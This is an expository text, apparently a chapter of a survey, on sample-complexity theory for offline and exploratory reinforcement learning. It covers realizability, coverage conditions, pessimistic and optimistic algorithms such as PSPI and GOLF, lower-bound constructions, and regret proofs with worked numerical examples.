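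Xie and Jiang (2020) showed in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* that realizability of Q* is sufficient under pushforward coverage. Their algorithm, the batch value-function tournament, compares candidate functions in pairs. In the episodic setting with values between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Take two functions f and f′ from F and round their values to a grid of width η. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if the rounded f agrees on them and the rounded f′ does too. At each step there are at most about 1/η² groups.
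2. Within each group, average the targets r + max over a′ of f(x′,a′) over the data. Let E(f; f′) be the root-mean-square difference between f and these group averages.
3. Do this for all pairs, and return the greedy policy of the f whose largest E(f; f′) over all opponents f′ is smallest.

The averages in the second step solve the double-sampling problem because each group contains many transitions, even if each state appears only once. They also do not require completeness, because a group average is the best constant prediction for its group, and a class that contains all such constants is never misspecified for the averaged problem.

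Q* has an error close to zero in every comparison, because it is nearly constant on each group and the average target in a group is the average of Q* there. Every bad candidate is compared with Q* at some point, and the groups from that comparison can represent Q*. The outcomes of comparisons without Q* do not matter.

In the two-step environment with states L and R, a rival had a lower naive squared loss than Q*. When the tournament compares the two on uniform data, the groups separate all pairs except the two actions "right", which have the same values anyway. The squared error summed over the steps is 0.096 for the rival and 0 for Q*, so the tournament picks Q*.

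The proof uses pushforward coverage to show that a bad candidate fails the test against Q*. Averaging within groups is equivalent to replacing the environment's transition probabilities with their averages over each group, and errors propagate according to these averaged transitions. If every transition probability is at most C_S·μ(x′), so is any average of them. Ordinary concentrability does not carry over to the averaged transitions, because a group may contain states that no policy reaches. In Foster and colleagues' example, both candidates pass the test because each function's value at the intermediate states matches its average target, which is 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4 under the first kind's function and 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2 under the second's.

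With ε measured as a fraction of the largest possible return, the sample size in the discounted model is of order C²·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). Halving ε takes 16 times as much data, rather than the usual four times, because the number of groups also grows like 1/ε². Jia and colleagues adapted the tournament for their upper bound for evaluation and showed that C̄ never exceeds the pushforward coefficient.

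The condition on the data is strong because the pushforward coefficient can be far larger than C_conc, as in the earlier example with a million successor states. The coefficient can still be small in some environments with arbitrarily many states, including those whose transitions factor through a few hidden states.

The tournament also has to go through all pairs in F, which is impossible for large classes. It is more practical for choosing among a few candidates, such as the outputs of several training runs. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it this way, with computation of order m²n for m candidates and n data points.

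### Adding a class of density ratios

Another way out keeps ordinary concentrability and gives the learner a second function class. For a policy π, let w_h^π(x,a) = d_h^π(x,a)/μ_h(x,a) be the density ratio between its occupancy and the data. For any candidate f, the policy's average Bellman error is an average over the data:

E under d_h^π of [f_h(x,a) − r − f_{h+1}(x′,π)] = E under μ_h of [w_h^π(x,a)·(f_h(x,a) − r − f_{h+1}(x′,π))],

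where f_{h+1}(x′,π) is the average of f_{h+1} over the actions that π takes in x′. The error is not squared, so the noise from the random next state averages out and one next state per pair is enough. Summed over the steps, these errors are equal to the difference between f's estimate of the policy's value and its true value.

In the environment with L and R, the rival's greedy policy plays b and then left. The rival's estimate of this policy's value is 0.6, but the true value is 0.2. The rival's error at the first step is 0.16. At the second step, it underestimates by 0.4 in L, which the policy reaches with probability 0.2, and overestimates by 0.4 in R, which the policy reaches with probability 0.8. Weighted by these probabilities, the errors sum to 0.16 − 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.4, which equals the overestimate of the policy's value.

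To evaluate a policy π, the learner can therefore pick the f in F that minimizes the largest weighted error over a class W of candidate ratios. If F contains Q^π and W contains w^π, a sample size polynomial in C_conc, H, 1/ε, log|F| and log|W| is enough. Finding a good policy requires W to also represent the occupancies of other policies.

Foster and colleagues warn that W may have to be very large without prior knowledge, and their environments are an example. The ratio for action 2 is positive on planted states and zero on unplanted ones, so W would need a function for every possible set of planted states, and log|W| would be of order N. A learner that can restart a simulator from the data distribution does not need such a class if F contains the value functions of all policies.

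Jia and colleagues also describe a 2023 result by Zanette that relaxes completeness. Zanette showed that evaluation remains possible if a coefficient of incompleteness β, which is 0 for a complete class, stays below 1.

### Linear classes that contain every policy's value function

For linear classes, trajectories do help more than separate transitions. Suppose the learner knows a d-dimensional feature vector φ(x,a) for each state-action pair, and for every policy π and step h there is a vector θ with Q_h^π(x,a) = φ(x,a)·θ. This all-policy realizability does not imply completeness. It also does not help if the data are separate transitions, because the two functions in Foster and colleagues' example can serve as features, which makes the example linear with d = 2.

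Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, proved that whole trajectories from one logging policy are enough to learn an ε-optimal policy. With rewards of up to 1 per step, a number of trajectories of order C_conc⁴·H⁷·d⁴/ε² is sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The result is consistent with Jia and colleagues' lower bound, which assumes only that F contains the Q-function of the policy under evaluation.

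The proof builds on a result by Weisz and colleagues about the range of a state, which is the largest difference in expected return that the choice of action there can make under any later policy. If no state has a small range, all-policy realizability implies that the transitions are linear in the features, and a linear class is then complete. This argument fails when some states have a small range, but the choice of action in those states hardly matters, so the learner can skip them. It follows the logged trajectory until it reaches a state with a larger range, adding up the rewards on the way. Separate transitions do not allow this because they do not include the steps that followed.

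In Foster and colleagues' example, every state after the first has range zero. A learner that skips them all averages the total rewards of the logged episodes that began with action 2, as an online learner would.

The learner does not know which states have a small range, so Tkachuk and colleagues describe the range approximately with on the order of H·d² parameters, up to logarithms, and search over them. They left open whether a computer could do this efficiently. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) reduces the number of trajectories by a factor of C_conc·d. It also shows that C_conc⁵·H⁷·d³/ε² trajectories, up to logarithms, are enough to evaluate any given policy if the learner knows the logging policy.

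*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) later gave an efficient algorithm that needs one convex regression per step of the horizon.

1. From a first batch of trajectories, compute an error margin W_h(x) for every state, which is large if the logged data contain little about the state's feature directions.
2. Work backwards from step H. For each trajectory in a fresh batch, add up the logged rewards from step h onwards until a later state where the fitted values of the best and worst actions differ by at least twice the margin. Stop there and add the fitted value of the best action minus the margin. If there is no such state, add up the rewards to the end of the episode.
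3. Fit a linear function to these totals by least squares, with constraints that keep its predictions in a plausible range.
4. After step 1 of the horizon, return the policy that is greedy for the fitted functions.

The totals in the second stage are unbiased samples of the return of an actual policy, so all-policy realizability guarantees that the regression target is linear. Suppose the fitted values are within the margin W of the true ones. At a stopping state, the best fitted value minus W is at most the true value of the best action. The best and worst fitted values differ by at least 2W there, so the best fitted value minus W is also at least the worst fitted value plus W, which is at least the true value of the worst action. Some random mixture of the truly best and worst actions therefore has exactly this value. The totals estimate the expected return of the policy that uses this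 mixture at stopping states and copies the logger elsewhere. The learner never has to compute this policy.

Zheng's algorithm uses on the order of C_conc·H⁷·d²/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time. It does not need to know the logging policy, but it needs complete trajectories and known bounds on C_conc and on the length of the vectors θ. Zheng also proves that the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable.

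### Verdicts for data that cover every policy

In all rows of the table the data cover every policy, and the state space may be arbitrarily large.

| Function class | Coverage and data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable and complete | Small C_conc, separate transitions | Learnable with fitted Q-iteration |
| Contains every policy's Q-function | Small C_conc, separate transitions | Not learnable in general (Foster and colleagues) |
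| Contains the Q-function of the policy to evaluate | Small C_conc, whole trajectories | Evaluation can take exponentially many trajectories in H (Jia and colleagues) |
| Contains Q* | Small C_conc, whole trajectories | Open for finding a good policy |
| Contains Q* | Pushforward coverage, separate transitions | Learnable, but the tournament is slow for large classes (Xie and Jiang) |
| Contains the Q-function of the policy to evaluate, with a second class that contains its density ratio | Small C_conc, separate transitions | Evaluation possible, at a cost that grows with the logarithm of the second class's size |
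| Linear, contains every policy's Q-function | Small C_conc, whole trajectories | Learnable (Tkachuk and colleagues), and efficiently so (Zheng) |

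## Data that cover only the optimal policy

Fitted Q-iteration needs data that cover every policy the learner might return. Real logs rarely do. Hospital records, for example, contain the treatments that doctors chose and very few of those they avoided. A more modest condition is that the data cover one good policy. The single-policy concentrability of a policy π is

C_π = the largest value of d_h^π(x,a) / μ_h(x,a) over all steps h and all pairs (x,a).

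In the environment with states L and R, the logger who rarely plays b has C_conc = 10. The optimal policy plays a and then goes left, and its coefficient C_π* on the same data is only 0.9/0.415 ≈ 2.2. If the logger never plays b, C_conc is infinite but C_π* is 2. A small C_π* does not show how hard an environment is to explore, because data drawn from π*'s own occupancy give C_π* = 1 in any environment.

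### Acting on the worst case

A learner can go wrong on such data by trusting an average from very few samples. Suppose slot machine 1 paid out in 700 of 1,000 logged plays and slot machine 2 paid out in both of its two logged plays. A learner that picks the machine with the highest average picks machine 2. A pessimistic learner instead compares lower confidence bounds. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, these are 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 for machine 1 and 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for machine 2, so it picks machine 1.

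Jiang and Xie show that the loss of this rule depends only on the uncertainty about the best machine. Let R(a) be the true average of machine a and R⁻(a) its lower bound. Let a* be the best machine and â the one with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*).

To apply the same idea to an MDP, the learner needs a lower bound on J(π) for every policy π in a class Π. It can get one from the policy's Bellman backup, (𝒯_h^π f)(x,a) = R_h(x,a) + E[f(x′,π)], where f(x′,π) is the average of f over the actions that π takes in x′. For each π, the learner uses the data to estimate the squared Bellman error of every function in F under this backup, with the variance correction of Antos and colleagues. It keeps the functions whose estimated error is below a threshold of order log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. Let J⁻(π) be the lowest value that any of the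 remaining functions assigns to π in the start state. The learner returns the policy π̂ that maximizes J⁻(π) over Π. The proof of its guarantee against any comparison policy π_c in Π has three steps.

1. Q^π has a Bellman error of zero, so with high probability it is among the remaining functions. Hence J⁻(π) ≤ J(π) for every π.
2. By the same argument as for the slot machines, J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − J⁻(π_c).
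3. J⁻(π_c) is the value that one of the remaining functions assigns to π_c. As in the proof for fitted Q-iteration, the error in this value is a sum of average Bellman errors, each at most √C_π_c times the root-mean-square error on the data.

Together these give

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant times H·√(C_π_c·log(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

The guarantee does not involve the occupancy of π̂, so the data need not cover it. The comparison policy can be any policy in Π, so the guarantee is useful even when the data cover a decent policy but not the optimal one.

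In exchange, the theorem requires F to contain Q^π for every π in Π and to be complete under the backup of π_c. A second class that contains the density ratio of π_c can replace completeness. A learner with a realizable class of models can apply the same rule to the worst model that fits the data, and then neither completeness nor the log|Π| term is needed.

### Pessimistic actor-critic methods

Evaluating every policy in Π is infeasible when the class is large. Jiang and Xie describe a more practical algorithm, PSPI, which Xie and four co-authors proposed in 2021. It alternates between a critic that evaluates the current policy pessimistically and an actor that improves it.

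1. Start with the policy π_1 that picks actions uniformly at random.
2. In round k, let f_k be the function that attains J⁻(π_k).
3. Update the policy so that π_{k+1}(a|x) is proportional to π_k(a|x)·exp(η·f_k(x,a)), where η is a step size.
4. After K rounds, return a mixture that draws one of the K policies at the start of each episode.

The loss of π_k relative to π_c is the sum of three terms. The first is how much higher f_k scores the actions of π_c than those of π_k, averaged over the states that π_c visits. The exponential update, a standard method for competing with a fixed choice when the scores change every round, makes the average of this term over K rounds shrink like √(log A/K). The second is the Bellman error of f_k under the occupancy of π_c, which single-policy coverage controls. The third is the value that f_k assigns to π_k minus its true value J(π_k), and pessimism ensures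 that this is at most zero.

PSPI requires completeness under the backup of every policy the actor can produce, a stronger assumption than the search over Π required. With linear features, the critic's problem is a convex quadratic programme. With neural networks, it is a minimax problem that is hard to tune, and practical versions use the step-by-step updates of Q-learning instead. Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee then fails, because these updates fix the values of later steps before pessimism at the start state can influence them.

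Another common practice is to penalise log(π(a|x)/π_D(a|x)), where π is the learned policy and π_D is the logging policy. The logarithm makes this penalty weak. If π takes an action a thousand times as often as π_D does, that adds only 6.9 to the penalty.

### Classes that contain only Q*

Many practical methods, such as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), fit a single function to approximate Q*. The natural assumption for them is that the function class F contains Q*, which is much weaker than requiring F to contain the Q-functions of all policies. But a candidate for Q* gives only the value of acting optimally, so the learner cannot use it to compute the worst-case value of an arbitrary policy. Instead, the learner usually picks, among the candidates that fit the data, the function f̂ with the lowest value in the start state, and follows its greedy policy.

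Liu and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the data are too few to narrow down the candidates. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and two candidates remain. The first assigns the actions values of 1 and 0, and the second assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The rule adopts the second candidate, whose best value is 0.51, and plays action 2, which earns nothing if the first candidate is right. Action 1 would earn at least 0.49 whichever candidate is right.

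Chen and Jiang (2022) prove a guarantee for this rule under two further assumptions. The first is that the learner has a class W containing the density ratio of π*, which lets it control average Bellman errors under π*. The second is an action gap, which means that in every state the best action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least Δ.

The gap limits how often π* departs from the greedy action of f̂. Let b be the sum over the steps of the average of 𝒯_h f̂_{h+1} − f̂_h under π*. Since Q* is also one of the candidates, f̂ assigns the start state at most its true optimal value. Along an episode of π*, the values under f̂ of the actions that π* takes therefore fall short of the highest values under f̂ by at most b in total, on average. If f̂ has an action gap of Δ, every departure from its greedy action adds at least Δ to this shortfall, so π* departs from it at most b/Δ times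 per episode on average. Each departure changes the return by at most 1, which gives J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ b/Δ. With b = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.01. Liu and colleagues note that Δ is the gap of f̂, which may be much smaller than that of Q*.

Two other papers replace the gap with regularization, a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With this penalty, the best action probabilities in each state are unique and change only slightly when the values change slightly. Zhan and colleagues (2022) assume that the learner has classes containing the optimal state values and the density ratio of π*, and their sample size grows like 1/ε⁶. Uehara and colleagues (2023) obtained 1/ε⁴ using a class that contains the regularized Q*, together with density ratios, and Liu and colleagues improved this to 1/ε².

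### A hard example with a complete class

With full coverage, Q*-realizability and completeness are enough. Liu and colleagues proved that they are not enough when the data cover only the optimal policy.

In their example, the learner chooses between actions u and v in the start state. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2. There are 2m middle states, half safe and half risky, but nothing marks which are which. The action with the higher chance of reward leads to a random safe state and the other to a random risky one. Each middle state has only one action, which gives no reward and leads from the safe states to a safe end state and from the risky states to a risky end state. In either end state, the learner picks red, blue or grey. One of red and blue is a trap.

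| Last action | Reward in the safe end state | Reward in the risky end state | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The trap colour | −2 | −2 | No |
| The other colour | 0 | 1 | No |

The optimal policy takes whichever of the actions u and v has the higher reward and then plays grey, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The environments differ in which of u and v has the higher reward, which colour is the trap, and which middle states are safe.

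Q* does not depend on which middle states are safe. A learner that knows the right last action earns 1 in either end state, so every middle state has value 1. Q* therefore depends only on which last action is right and which of u and v has the higher expected first reward. Each has two possibilities, so F needs four functions. F is also complete, because the backup of any function's last-step values is 1 at every middle state. The backup of that constant is the expected first reward plus 1, which is 3/2 + Δ for one of u and v and 3/2 for the other, and F covers both cases.

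The logger picks u or v at random and always plays grey at the end. The optimal policy plays its first action, visits each safe middle state, and plays grey in the safe end state twice as often as the logger does, so C_π* = 2. C_conc is infinite because the data contain neither red nor blue.

A learner with these data should play grey at the end, because in the risky end state grey gives a reward of 0, while guessing a colour gives (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 on average. The learner's return then depends only on whether it chooses u or v, and the wrong choice lowers its return by 1 + Δ.

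The learner can choose between u and v by comparing how often each yields a reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Alternatively, it can look for a middle state that one transition reaches by u or v and another transition leaves for an end state. One such match is enough to make the choice. With n transitions per step there are about n²/(2m) matches, so the learner needs n to be of order √m.

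Liu and colleagues prove that there is no quicker way. If m ≥ 4n², the learner's average loss over all the environments is at least

½·(1 + Δ)·(1 − 6n²/m − 4√n·Δ).

Suppose the middle states are ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white images, so 2m = 2^100, and let Δ = 0.0001. With 390,000 transitions per step, the learner still loses at least 0.375 on average, a quarter of what the optimal policy earns. It would need about 270 million transitions to pick the better-paying action from the payouts with 95% confidence. With only two million middle states, 2,450 transitions per step would give a 95% chance of a match.

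To bring in the accuracy ε, Liu and colleagues add a new first state that leads to this example with probability 4ε and otherwise to a chain of states without rewards. An overall loss of at most ε then requires a loss of at most 1/4 in the example, but only a fraction 4ε of the data comes from it. The number of samples must therefore be at least of order

(1/ε)·min(√|X|, 1/Δ²).

From whole trajectories, a learner could immediately tell whether u or v leads to the safe end state. Liu and colleagues prevent this as Jia and colleagues did, by adding middle steps in which the logger often jumps to a random middle state. C_π* is then at most 4, and the learner needs on the order of min(2^H, √|X|, 1/Δ²)/ε trajectories, up to a polynomial factor in H.

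### Why Q* does not identify a safe policy

In this example, the learner can determine Q* almost exactly wherever it has data, because the four candidates agree on all the middle states and on grey, and differ by at most Δ in the start state. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ lowers the expected return by only Δ.

Q* gives the value of a state to a learner that acts optimally afterwards. The risky middle states have value 1 only for a learner that knows which colour is the trap. A learner that has to play grey earns 1 from the safe states and 0 from the risky ones, and no function in F captures this difference. The Q-function of a policy that always plays grey captures it, and the guarantee for pessimistic actor-critic methods assumes that F contains such functions. Here F would need one for each way of dividing the middle states into safe and risky, so log|F|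 would be of order m.

A large gap in Q* does not help a learner compete with a covered policy other than the optimal one. Suppose that u always yields a reward with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.5, whichever of them leads to the safe states. The data still cover the policy that goes to the safe end state and plays grey. The learner soon learns that u yields a reward more often, but it still does not know which action leads to the safe states. If it guesses wrong, its value is lower than that policy's by a constant amount.

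Linear function classes are an exception. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Golowich and Moitra that Q*-realizability, completeness and single-policy coverage suffice for these classes.

### Decision complexity and estimation error

Liu and colleagues separate the problem of estimating Q* from the problem of choosing a policy by means of a game. Let F_conf be the set of candidates for Q* that fit the data. The learner picks a probability distribution ρ over policies, and an opponent picks any model M whose optimal Q-function is in F_conf. The opponent's payoff is

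J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[J_M(π)] − γ·(the largest D(f, M) over f in F_conf),

where π_M is the optimal policy of M and γ is a positive constant. D(f, M) is the square of f's average Bellman error in M, summed over an episode of π_M. The online version of this theory measures the discrepancy along the learner's own policy, but an offline learner's policy produces no new data with which to test a model.

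The decision complexity is the opponent's best payoff when the learner picks the best ρ. The opponent can choose the true environment M*, so the learner's expected loss is at most the decision complexity plus γ times the largest D(f, M*). That largest value is the estimation error, which is usually of order C_π*/n.

In the hard example, all four candidates are within Δ of each other along the optimal policy, so the discrepancy is Δ². Without further information, the learner's average loss is at least (1 + Δ)/2, so the decision complexity is at least (1 + Δ)/2 − γΔ². To make this small, γ has to be of order 1/Δ², and the estimation term γ·C_π*/n is then small only if n is well above 1/Δ².

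Liu and colleagues give three conditions that control each part.

| Part | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decision complexity | Action gap | The best action under Q* is ahead by at least Δ in every state |
| Decision complexity | Curved decision boundary | Q* is linear in known features, and its value drops by at least a fixed power of the distance from the best action's features |
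| Decision complexity | Regularization | The objective includes a penalty such as the divergence from a reference policy |
| Estimation error | Bellman completeness | A known class contains the backup of every function in F |
| Estimation error | Density ratios | A known class contains the density ratio of π* |
| Estimation error | Low Bellman rank | Average Bellman errors factor into d-dimensional vectors for policies and functions, the vectors of the logging policies cover that of π*, and each data point contains two independent transitions from the same logging policy |

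Any condition on decision complexity works with any condition on estimation error, which gives nine learnable settings. Chen and Jiang had already covered the action gap with density ratios, and Uehara and colleagues regularization with density ratios. The other seven are new. Regularization with completeness matches the setting of CQL, and Liu and colleagues give the first sample-size guarantee for CQL with general function classes. Their algorithm for the action gap depends on the gap of Q* rather than that of f̂, and does not require the value of the gap in advance.

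### Imitating an expert from logs

Imitation learning also starts from data that cover one policy. The learner sees an expert's states and actions, but no rewards, and tries to get nearly as much reward as the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that if F is assumed to contain the expert's Q-function, Q^E, learning from logged expert trajectories alone can take on the order of |X|/ε trajectories, even if the expert is optimal, the horizon is 2 and F has only two functions. Learning from logs is possible under a stronger condition, such as a small policy class that contains the expert's policy.

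The expert's loss of value when a learner's policy π replaces it shows what the logs lack:

J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over h of E under d_h^π of [Q_h^E(x,π_E) − Q_h^E(x,π)].

The average is over the states the learner visits, which the expert's logs may not cover. A learner that can query the expert in those states avoids this problem.

The algorithm of Viano and colleagues, OVI, learns the policy one step at a time. At step h, it follows the policy learned so far to reach a set of states and asks the expert for an action in each. It then alternates between finding the function in F that assigns the expert's actions the highest values relative to the current policy's, and shifting the policy towards actions with high values under that function. If the total reward is at most 1, it needs on the order of H⁵·log A·log|F|/ε⁴ queries, up to logarithmic factors. In the environments used to prove the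 lower bound, a single query in a state that the expert never visits is enough.

Viano and colleagues also tested OVI on four standard control tasks. The expert network had 64 neurons per layer, and the learner networks had between 2 and 64. Methods that copy the expert's actions did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the learner network shrank, while OVI performed well even with two.

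## Exploring when a covering distribution exists but is unknown

An online learner has no previously collected data, and it cannot sample from μ*, the distribution that attains C_cov, because μ* depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Xie and colleagues proved that an existing algorithm called GOLF finds a near-optimal policy without estimating μ* if coverability is small and the function class is complete.

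### The GOLF algorithm

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) introduced GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting). The algorithm keeps a dataset D_h for each step h, initially empty, and a confidence set of candidates for Q*, initially the whole class F. Each episode t goes as follows.

1. Optimistic choice: find the function f^t in the confidence set with the highest value at the start state, the maximum over a of f_1(x_1,a).
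2. New episode: play the greedy policy π^t of f^t once.
3. New data: add the transition (x_h, a_h, r_h, x_{h+1}) to D_h for every step h.
4. New confidence set: keep every f in F that satisfies, at every step h,

L_h(f_h, f_{h+1}) − min over g in F_h of L_h(g, f_{h+1}) ≤ β,

where L_h(g, f_{h+1}) is the sum of (g(x,a) − r − max over a′ of f_{h+1}(x′,a′))² over the transitions in D_h.

After T episodes, GOLF returns one of the T policies, picked uniformly at random.

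The left-hand side of the test is the corrected squared loss from the offline theory, where subtracting the minimum cancels the noise from the random next state. Fitted Q-iteration would accept only the f_h with the smallest loss, and Jin and colleagues describe GOLF's test as a relaxed version of that rule, with a tolerance of β. The tolerance is fixed at c log(TH|F|/δ) for a constant c, while the losses are sums over a growing dataset, so after t episodes a candidate's average excess loss can be at most β/t. GOLF applies the test to all of F after each episode, so a function rejected by chance can be accepted later.

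With high probability Q* is in the confidence set, so the optimistic choice f^t assigns the start state at least the optimal value. If π^t achieves this value, it is an optimal policy. If it falls short, f^t has a positive Bellman error at some state-action pairs that π^t visits, and the episode tends to provide evidence against f^t.

The combination lock shows how quickly this can work. Let the reward at the end of the chain be 1, and let F_h contain two functions, one for each action, that equal 1 for that action on the chain and 0 everywhere else. This class is complete because the backup of either function in F_{h+1} is 1 for the correct action at step h and 0 elsewhere. There are 2^H candidates, one for each possible guess at the sequence of correct actions, and all of them assign the start state a value of 1.

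GOLF plays one of the candidates, and its first wrong guess, at some step j, leads to the dead end. The candidate gave that action a value of 1, but the target is 0, which the other function in F_j predicts perfectly, so each such episode adds 1 to the excess loss at step j. Once the excess is above β, the half of the candidates that share that wrong guess fail the test. With H = 20, T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, β is about 29, so the learner fails at most 30 times per step and 600 times in all. A random player reaches the reward about once in a million episodes.

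These figures measure the number of episodes, not computing time. Choosing optimistically requires searching the whole confidence set, and Jin and colleagues point out that this cannot be done efficiently in general.

### The regret bound

Let Π be the set of greedy policies of the functions in F, and let F be complete. Xie and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of GOLF after T episodes is at most a constant times

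H·√(C_cov·T·log(TH|F|/δ)·log T).

The number of states does not appear. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is H·√(C_cov·T·log|F|). It follows that GOLF finds an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes of order

H²·C_cov·log|F|/ε²,

again up to logarithmic factors. Fitted Q-iteration needed a number of transitions per step of the same form, with C_conc in place of C_cov. An episode gives one transition per step, so the two figures are comparable. As far as these upper bounds go, a learner that has to explore needs more data than one that receives samples from μ* only by logarithmic factors.

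For H = 10, C_cov = 10, a million functions and a million episodes, the leading term is 10·√(10 × 10⁶ × 13.8), or about 117,500. That is 0.12 per episode, when the best possible return is 1. The average falls to 0.1 after about 1.4 million episodes. With δ = 0.05, the logarithmic factors raise the bound for a million episodes to about 670,000, and the average then takes about 67 million episodes to reach 0.1, even without the unspecified constant.

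The dependence on C_cov, T and log|F| is optimal in general, because contextual bandits are a special case with C_cov = A, where the best possible regret is of order √(A·T·log|F|). With a fixed start state, a contextual bandit has H = 2, so this argument does not show whether the dependence on H is optimal.

Jin and colleagues had already proved a bound of the form H·√(d·T·β) for GOLF. Here d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies such that, for each policy, some function has a large average Bellman error under it but small errors under all the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm but needed a new proof, because d can be large even when coverability is small.

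### Regret as a sum of Bellman errors

Let b_h^t = f_h^t − 𝒯_h f_{h+1}^t be the Bellman error of the function chosen in episode t, and let d_h^t be the occupancy of its policy π^t. Let N_h^t(x,a) = d_h^1(x,a) + … + d_h^{t−1}(x,a) be the expected number of visits to (x,a) at step h under the policies played before episode t.

The confidence set gives two guarantees that hold for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One is that Q* always passes the test. Q*_h is the true average of the targets computed from Q*_{h+1}, so another function in F_h can fit them better only by fitting noise, and β allows for that. The other is that the chosen function has a small squared Bellman error on the earlier policies:

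the sum over all (x,a) of N_h^t(x,a)·b_h^t(x,a)² is at most a constant times β.

The second guarantee relies on completeness. Since the backup 𝒯_h f_{h+1} is in F_h, the smallest loss in the test is no larger than the backup's loss. Any f that passes therefore has a loss within β of its own backup's loss, and this difference estimates the squared Bellman error. Without the backup in F_h, a bad f could pass, as in the offline version of the test. Because each policy depends on earlier episodes, the samples are not independent, so Jin and colleagues use a concentration inequality for martingales, which only requires the noise in each new sample to average zero given the past.

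Since Q* is in the confidence set, the value v_t that f^t assigns to the start state is at least J(π*). The identity from the proof for fitted Q-iteration then gives

J(π*) − J(π^t) ≤ v_t − J(π^t) = sum over h of E[b_h^t] under d_h^t.

Fitted Q-iteration also had to control errors under π*, and the data had to cover that policy. Optimism removes this term and leaves only errors under the policy that the learner is about to play. (Pessimism did the reverse for offline data and left only errors under the comparison policy.)

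The remaining step is to relate the average error under the new policy to the squared error under the old ones. The offline proof used the largest ratio between two occupancies to do this. Here that ratio can be infinite, because the new policy may visit pairs that no earlier policy could reach.

### The burn-in phase

Xie and colleagues deal with this by splitting the episodes separately for each pair (x,a). A pair is in its burn-in phase at step h while N_h^t(x,a) is below C_cov·μ*_h(x,a). Only the proof uses this threshold, so the learner does not need to know it.

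Bellman errors are at most 1 in absolute value, so a pair (x,a) contributes at most the total occupancy it receives during burn-in. That total is below C_cov·μ*_h(x,a) before the last burn-in episode, and by the definition of coverability the last episode adds at most another C_cov·μ*_h(x,a). Each pair therefore contributes at most 2·C_cov·μ*_h(x,a), including any that never leave burn-in. Since μ*_h sums to 1, all pairs together contribute at most 2·C_cov per step of the horizon, or 2·H·C_cov in total. With H = 10 and C_cov = 10, this is 200, compared with 117,500 for the leading term.

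A pair can complete its burn-in phase without the learner ever having seen it. At the step that determines C_cov, the threshold C_cov·μ*_h(x,a) is exactly the reachability of the pair. If a thousand equally likely images replace L in the earlier environment with states L and R, each image has a reachability of 0.0009. One episode with the policy that plays a and then left gives each of the thousand pairs (image, left) an occupancy of 0.0009. This ends the burn-in phase for all of them, although the learner has seen at most one image. The test on f^t controls an average over the occupancy, not just the error on the images seen, so one example can stand in for the others.

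### From old policies to the new one

For pairs past their burn-in phase, fix a step h and write each term d^t·b^t as (d^t/√N^t)·(√N^t·b^t). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these products over all episodes and pairs by

√(sum of (d^t)²/N^t) × √(sum of N^t·(b^t)²).

The second factor is at most of order √(β·T), because the test keeps the inner sum below a constant times β in each of the T episodes. The first factor measures how much the policies keep changing, and the proof uses coverability to bound it.

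After burn-in, N^t is at least half of N^t + C_cov·μ*. One of the two factors d^t in the numerator is at most the pair's reachability m(x,a). So the first sum is at most

2 × the sum over (x,a) of m(x,a) × the sum over t of u_t, where u_t = d^t/(N^t + C_cov·μ*).

For any one pair, the sum of u_t over t grows only logarithmically. Each u_t lies between 0 and 1, because d^t is at most C_cov·μ*, and for such numbers u ≤ 2·log(1 + u). Since 1 + u_t is the ratio of N^{t+1} + C_cov·μ* to N^t + C_cov·μ*, the logarithms telescope to the logarithm of the ratio of the last denominator to the first. This is at most log(T + 1), so the u_t sum to at most 2·log(T + 1). For instance, if every policy visits the pair as often as possible and the threshold equals the pair's reachability, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After a million episodes they add up to 14.4, while the bound is 27.6.

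The reachabilities m(x,a) at one step sum to at most C_cov, by the closed form for coverability. The first sum is therefore at most 4·C_cov·log(T + 1). Multiplying the two square roots and adding up the H steps gives regret of at most

2·H·C_cov + a constant times H·√(C_cov·β·T·log T),

which is the theorem. The proof uses both forms of coverability. The existence of μ* bounds each pair's contribution, and the sum of reachabilities keeps the total over a huge number of pairs finite.

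### Why the errors have to be squared

An algorithm could instead test whether each candidate's average Bellman error under the earlier policies is close to zero, but positive and negative errors can cancel. In the two-step environment, the rival to Q* gave (L, left) a value of 0.6 (true value 1) and (R, left) a value of 0.4 (true value 0). If the earlier policies always went left and reached L and R equally often, the rival's average error at the second step is (−0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0, so it passes the test. But under a policy that plays b and then left, its average error is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.24. A squared-error test would have ruled out the rival, since its average squared error on the old data is 0.16.

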